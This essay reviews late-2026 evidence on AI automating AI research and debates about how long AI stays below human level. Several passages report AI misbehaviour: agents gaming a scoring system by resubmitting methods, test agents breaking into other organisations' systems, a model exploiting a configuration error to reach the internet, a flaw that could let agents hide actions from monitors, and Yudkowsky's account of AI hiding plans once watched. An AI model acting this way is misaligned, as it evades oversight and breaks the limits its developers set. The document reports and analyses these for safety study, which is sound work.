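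*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), an article from Anthropic, reports that this horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure with its existing tasks. The horizon doubled every seven months in METR's early estimates and about every four months in later ones. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that part of the gain came from moving money into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that this shift could not go on forever.

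That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

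These headline figures are for a 50% chance of success. In February 2026 METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours (later revised to about 12), but its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or nearly five hours. The actual gap is fourteenfold, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for the model, since it fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones.

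METR's curve has this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The two February figures give a *b* of about 0.53. If the curve is extended, Opus 4.6 would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes, and 95% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes. The last figure is too rough to take literally, but a claim about task length depends heavily on the reliability someone needs. A 50% chance may be enough for a researcher who can quickly check the result, while handing over a week's work without checking it requires far better odds.

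The people METR times are also skilled generalist programmers, not specialists in each task. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, says a specialist could be up to ten times faster. An AI laboratory's researchers are experts in their own code, so an AI that completes a ten-hour task on METR's scale may save them only one hour.

### OpenAI's agents on real research tasks

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. That roughly describes a high-infrahuman system. But Help Net Security reported at the time that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

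In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents succeed without help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's. The other two come from fitting a METR-style curve to those success rates, using the middle of each range as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
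| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The agents' horizon doubled about every five months at 50% reliability, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but hardly changed at 80%. The calculation is rough, especially for short tasks, which lie outside the two ranges, but it helps explain why people looking at the same company disagree about whether progress is fast.

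Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that popular forecasts are far too high. At 80% reliability, he puts the horizon at about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 for OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on general test scores and METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those trends predict.

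A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest pace. So the size of the gap matters less than whether it is closing, and on Naam's figures it is growing. But those figures may understate progress, because researchers choose what to give their agents and may try harder tasks as the agents improve, while METR gives every model the same tasks. Impossible tasks also make an 80% threshold harder to reach. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and Naam's adjustment for this is uncertain.

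In OpenAI's results, agents' success rates varied surprisingly by type of task. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These results suggest that AI still falls short in some of the coding that AI research requires, as well as in judgement.

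Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI's September report in which the company's median researcher used roughly $600 worth of agent time a day by late August, at list prices. The median for October, reported in November, was $2,400 a day, and one researcher in ten used $23,000 or more. This spending shows that the researchers value the agents, but a researcher can also spend a lot on failed attempts.

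OpenAI came closer to measuring what the agents add when it surveyed researchers on what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with the agents and 60% of its staff would do as well as the full team without them, the agents are worth about a 1.7-fold increase in staff. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they imply a much smaller gain than most claims about individual productivity.

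### Anthropic's figures about itself

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Before the preview of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that share was less than 5%, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Favaro and Clark add that the average engineer was producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Neither figure measures the automation share, because no count of code does, and Anthropic did not claim to be progressing eight times as fast.

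Favaro and Clark's description of how Claude and people divide the work is more informative. They write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, and that engineers can give it a loosely described problem and let it find the method, though people still supply the goal.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This index comes closer than lines of code to measuring the share of R&D that is automated, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading work is also different from choosing which work to do, and a quarter of the work could account for much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

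Anthropic has also estimated how much faster its models are improving. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold the company set itself as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that it had passed that factor. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing and safety document released with the model in September, still reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

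### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR check these claims from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside study of a laboratory's research so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

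METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for the model Haiku 5.5 had put this ratio at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

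The result depends heavily on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The test tasks are also easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

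METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If its central figures are right, Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or 38% of the current pace. Without AI's contribution, the pace would still be about 1.2 times the earlier one. By this arithmetic, people contribute most of the improvement, as the definition of high-infrahuman requires. AI's true share is somewhat larger, because researchers were already getting some help from it in the earlier period.

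Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what people had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the laboratory could be moving only twice as fast, according to the speed-up formula, if the work that AI accelerates had taken up about 55% of the time and everything else continued at its old pace.

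Some critics think money explains more of the acceleration than METR allows. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it, and adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause, but a laboratory can also spend more on experiments, staff and agents. The same gain can be attributed to both spending and AI labour, because an economist would count an agent that costs $2,400 a day as an expense and METR would count it as labour.

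Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

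Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a further worry, that METR cannot be much of a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR took no payment, but Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic is some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

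In share-offering documents quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought that it already had, in a personal comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The central figures are a 1.9-fold pace, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That is slightly less than a doubling from AI alone, but the uncertainty is much larger than the shortfall.

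### Can agents do the research itself?

AI can make a laboratory twice as fast without having any good research ideas. Kirgis and colleagues tested for such ideas with what they call shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

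The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which was several releases behind the best models by November.

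METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first failure is more informative because designing evaluations is part of AI research. But it rests on the judgement of METR's staff, and a panel from another organisation might have been more generous.

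The result is less one-sided on the NanoGPT speedrun, a task with a clear score in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the March 2026 code and up to $10,000 to spend on it, and they made only small contributions.

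In this case the agents could check every idea by running the code, so a lack of feedback does not explain the result. The code was already highly optimised, which left few easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low apples, which makes it very useful in a new orchard and nearly useless in one that people have already picked over. The comparison also shows how agents could add a lot to a laboratory's output without raising its long-run pace. A new training method makes more easy improvements available, the agents find them quickly, and further progress then depends on the next method.

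### Why more code yields less finished work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studies a company outside the leading laboratories that had set a "2x" target for AI-assisted work. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

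The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of the changes. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI's changes were larger than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, though reviewers accepted them just as often.

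This is one company, and it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. That figure is a minimum, because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed changes with signs of AI authorship less often than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it.

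The extra code does not always lead to more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described by MIT Sloan, September 2026). Deciding what to build, checking it and getting people to adopt it had become the slower steps, much as Amdahl's law would predict.

Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code while its models improved about twice as fast, which suggests that in AI research, too, much of the increase in code doesn't lead to better results. The loss could have been smaller there than in other fields, because a laboratory is its own customer and a training method either improves the model or doesn't.

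### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A twofold acceleration does not show that the feedback has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, for the feedback to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They calculated that each point had raised it by only about 9% since the arrival of coding agents.

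Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon would have to double research productivity, since 1.15⁵ is about 2. At 9% a point, each doubling raises productivity by about half.

The estimate rests largely on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are unreliable. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and their paper finds signs that the return per point has been rising. To improve the estimate, outsiders would need figures that no laboratory publishes in full, such as how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI.

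Cunningham and colleagues also explain how feedback could look self-sustaining for a while and then fade. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it free would only cut the total to $50 million. Progress would speed up and then stall unless AI began to help with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Outside tests of judgement fit that expectation.

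In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who published a model of takeoff in 2023, drew further conclusions from METR's findings. He now expected full automation of AI R&D considerably sooner than before, but he became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. He argued that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold everything back, though a shortage could still set in later. Ruling out those claims depends on METR having attributed the acceleration correctly.

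Other researchers also now expect the turning point sooner than they did before. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper with tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the magazine Exame. Such extrapolations assume that success at long, checkable tasks will carry over to work that is hard to check, and the November tests give little support for that so far.

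### Revenue and adoption

Revenue bears on a different claim, that AI has large effects before it can automate everything. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counted fast-growing revenue, especially Anthropic's, among the signs of an acceleration. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Customers are clearly willing to pay for AI before it can match a good researcher.

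However, sales are poor evidence about AI R&D because they can grow even if a company's models stay the same, such as when the company gets more chips to serve customers or more businesses hear about its products. Effects on buyers are also smaller than the spending suggests. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits was unchanged at 37%.

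### Where current systems fit

On the public evidence, the best systems of late 2026 are high-infrahuman at AI R&D. They do most of the coding and much of the experimental work, and they probably speed up at least one laboratory substantially. People still choose most of the goals and have most of the important ideas. In McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. According to METR's interviews, the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance and much less from AI working alone.

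In Yudkowsky's 2002 scheme, this is late in the stage of strong programmer domination. Anthropic's figure of 26% would be a sign of the next stage, weak domination, if "leading" includes having the ideas. Yudkowsky did not anticipate how much AI could speed up the whole laboratory during the earlier stage, when programmers still have the ideas but can test them much sooner.

This placement could already be out of date. Outside researchers mostly test public models, while METR's data included three internal models that were better. A laboratory can also give an agent far more computing power than Kirgis and colleagues could afford. But the internal models would have to be much better at research judgement to change the conclusion, and the people who use them told METR that they were directing the work themselves.

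The evidence so far is mixed on the rival arguments about how AI will pass through human level. As Christiano expected, weaker systems have helped improve their successors. But Yudkowsky's argument that AI has no reason to stop at human level has also held up, since none of these measures shows a plateau, and the early, useful stage has not made the later one look slow. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away.

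The same data can support either a short or a fairly long period just below human level. A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can handle is a crude stand-in for the range of human researchers. At METR's latest doubling time, that increase takes a year. At the pace implied by OpenAI's success rates between March and October, it takes about 17 months at 50% reliability and about five years at 80%. Task length is not the same as research ability, and any of these rates could change. If laboratories can catch and discard failures with little effort, the shorter figures are the better guide. If a person has to examine each result, the period could last for years even while the headline numbers keep doubling.

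## What a long or short stay below human level would change

How long AI stays just below human level matters mainly because of what people could do in that time. In five years, governments could pass laws and correct them, and developers could see several generations of AI fail in ways they could still fix. In one year, many governments would struggle to pass even one law. But reckless developers would get the extra time too, and people may waste it.

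### Warning

Early systems serve as a warning of more capable ones. If weaker AI comes first and has large effects, as Christiano expects, it will already be doing jobs and causing accidents, so voters and officials won't need a theory of superintelligence to take an interest.

Institutions need this warning because they can't speed up as much as research can. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem by compressing the events of the past century into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision made under a 24-hour deadline would have been quite different and much riskier.

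Forethought thinks AI could soon cause a similar compression, and that even a well-behaved superintelligence could not solve every problem this creates. Some problems will arrive before it does. Some solutions are possible only beforehand, such as agreements to share power. A company that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to promise to share, but once it has won, it may not. Forethought therefore recommends starting now on several jobs:

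- spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties
- building and testing AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before a crisis requires them
- removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI
- drafting laws for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space

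The high-infrahuman period is a good time for this work, because AI is already useful enough to try out as an adviser but nobody yet has a superintelligence. If the period is short, most of the work has to be finished beforehand.

Yudkowsky doubts that warnings lead to sensible action. In 2021 he pointed out that Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans, yet Congress had not treated it as a warning to prepare for a serious pandemic. He expected government agencies to respond to an AI disaster by demanding bigger budgets. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he also worried that officials would turn public fear of AI into an argument for building it first.

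A longer stay below human level could even make AI accidents less effective as warnings. Covid deaths were spread over many months, which gave the public time to get used to them. Similarly, people who have lived with minor AI accidents for five years may ignore one that would have alarmed them in the first year.

### Learning from weaker systems

Engineers learn a lot from failures, and they can recover from failures in a system too weak to do irreparable harm. The longer AI stays in the infrahuman range, the more failures they can study and the more fixes they can try.

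Yudkowsky replies that going slowly does not remove the hardest step. At some point AI becomes able to overpower the people who run it, and the safety methods have to work then, even though nobody could safely test them under those conditions. He compares this to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, what people learn from the baby has to hold for an adult that could burn the city down.

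Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the AI that people can safely study and the AI that could kill them. Developers notice early signs of twelve and think of six others in advance, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise has a 10% chance of being fatal, and the fixes for the other eighteen all work, the chance of survival is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If developers discover three of the six in a few more years and fix those too, the chance rises to 73%. But if each surprise has a 50% chance of being fatal, the extra years raise it only from about 2% to 12.5%. More time therefore makes survival likely only if most surprises are harmless. Yudkowsky also doubts that even two-thirds of the fixes would carry over to the AI that could kill people.

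Christiano accepts that people have to get the critical step right the first time, but thinks they can learn useful things before it. How much they can learn depends on what changes between the earlier tests and that step. A carmaker can rely on crash tests because the cars it sells are almost exact copies of the ones it wrecked. A satellite builder has less reason for confidence, because it can test parts in a vacuum chamber but not without gravity. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument adds that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia. The critic thinks that if developers get their methods against cheating to work well and then scale AI up slowly, those methods will probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective compute.

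The same critic guessed that three years with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Wildly superhuman AI would then arrive in a world that already had years of experience with AI about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that he doubts companies would use two extra years well enough to save anyone.

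Lessons are hardest to carry over if the AI is working against its developers, because it may behave well only while it is weak. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI with harmful goals would plot openly at first, perhaps well before it learned to hide its plans. It would not yet have realised that its operators were watching and would respond. Once it realised this, it would hide its plans, and its operators, seeing the bad behaviour stop, might conclude that their latest training method had worked.

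If AIs plot openly before they learn to hide it, a long infrahuman period gives people more time to catch one doing so. The extra time helps only if they then find out why the AI was plotting, because training away the visible signs may teach it to hide them. Yudkowsky also expected hiding to start earlier in systems that learn to predict human writing, because so much of that writing is about people guessing what others think.

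Today's models still seem to show much of their misbehaviour openly. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 tries to cheat, the attempt tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of later models.

### AI help with safety research

AI could also do some of the safety research itself. But the same systems also speed up capability research, the work of making AI more powerful, so the net effect depends on which kind of research they speed up more. If AI makes capability research *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, the amount of safety research people and AI complete before AI passes human level is multiplied by *s*/*c*. With *c* = 2 and *s* = 1.5, safety research goes 1.5 times as fast but has half as much time, so they complete only 75% as much as people would have without AI's help.

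There is some reason to fear that *s* will be smaller. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a developer can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, but cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Safety researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements and that AI trained on human approval will learn to produce work whose errors people don't notice. An honest AI could therefore help produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

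Part of the danger is overestimating how much evidence several tests provide together. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the misses are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that assumption hides the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption, and they can produce far more research than people can check for shared errors.

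The first of the two cases from 2026 tests AI on work where success is easier to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on a single safety problem, which was to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

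For each fault, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.
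4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement over the original model a method achieved. Raising a test result from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, achieves 75% of it. The program combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any test result unimproved scored zero. Anthropic reports final scores of 26% to 96%, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

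Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which researchers submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while each person had to submit an idea without trying it. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% for the agents and 20% for people on deception, also compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. By Anthropic's account, the agents beat the *best* human proposal on deception by only 20%. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

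In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples in around 60 hours for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment comes closest to the situation that matters, in which a weaker AI makes its successor safer. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to correct.

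The study shows that a high-infrahuman system can do useful safety research once someone has identified the fault and built good tests for it. The tests matter because methods that agents developed against only one did not work more generally. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not help with faults nobody has found yet. They also expect safety to improve more slowly than capability when a fault appears only after days of work, because agents could no longer test hundreds of ideas at half an hour each.

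There were also signs of the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe. On flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic method, so the proposals were far from independent. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

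A longer infrahuman period would let AI complete a lot of measurable safety work. It would help much less with deciding what to measure or whether the combined evidence is good enough, unless AI's judgement improves during that time. If its judgement improves only as it reaches human level, most of the help with these decisions will come late.

### The number of competitors

The length of the stay also affects how close other developers are when the first one passes human level. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. If the leading American developer crosses the high-infrahuman range in three months, it will leave the range before Chinese developers enter it. If crossing takes three years, Chinese developers will be most of the way through when the leader reaches human level, and smaller companies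 may be too.

Having several developers at a similar level makes it harder for one company or government to use superintelligence to take power, a risk that Forethought ranks among the major dangers. Rivals can also check one another's safety claims.

But each additional developer also adds a chance that something goes wrong. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that becomes deadly if its owner gives it too much computing power. The first developer might hold back, and so might the second a year later. Within another two years, other companies, hobbyists and intelligence agencies would have copies, and one of them would turn the power up. If each developer had a 5% chance of doing this, the chance that nobody did would be 86% with three developers and 36% with twenty. The growing number of developers is his main reason for thinking that delay alone saves nobody. He still preferred the world to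 end a year later rather than immediately, and he thought that even a lucky breakthrough in safety would take time to put into practice.

Rivals might not join a deliberate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It therefore expects limits on American computing power to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

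A rough calculation supports this, but only narrowly. According to Forethought, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, halving a developer's computing power would set its training runs back by log 2 / log 4.5 years, or about five and a half months. That is most of the present lead, but less than half of the lead ChinaTalk estimates there would be without close following. Fewer chips would also mean fewer experiments, so the delay could be longer.

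### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

The second case began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computer systems. The agents were still high-infrahuman and did no irreparable harm, so these incidents were the kind of warning that a stay below human level should provide.

In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. Their stated reason was the automation of research, not the incidents.

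In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for "an extra year or two". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and later that month the main laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

The companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks.

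OpenAI did use the time to strengthen its safeguards. Before July it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. A permanent increase of that size is better evidence than a two-week pause that the company learned something.

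In September, after a first round of fixes, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

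This sequence partly supports each side. Developers found real faults in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and corrected them before training stronger systems. But most of the work went into containment and monitoring. These methods would be least reliable against a system cleverer than its monitors. A second failure within weeks suggests that developers don't yet know how many such faults remain.

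The pauses were also very short compared with what Amodei had asked for. At the latest pace measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can handle grows by about 30% in six weeks and tenfold in a year. Even a six-week delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers keep working while a training run is on hold.

Governments did less, and Axios notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November he published a second part, proposing mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators in the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for labs to prove their safeguards work before each further step.

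The proposed wait would directly slow the feedback from AI to AI. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, an improvement's effect doubles every 18 months. Adding the full wait to every six-month cycle would lengthen that doubling time to between 24 and 27 months. The wait would also guarantee some time to study each model before it helped to build its successor.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, objects that large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't, so the rules would protect the companies proposing them. This is a fair criticism of auditing every small custom model, but it is a weaker criticism of a wait that applies only to the few companies using leading models to build better ones.

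Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubting that the rules would be strict enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access they had promised. Both companies could have kept that promise without waiting for a law or for their competitors.
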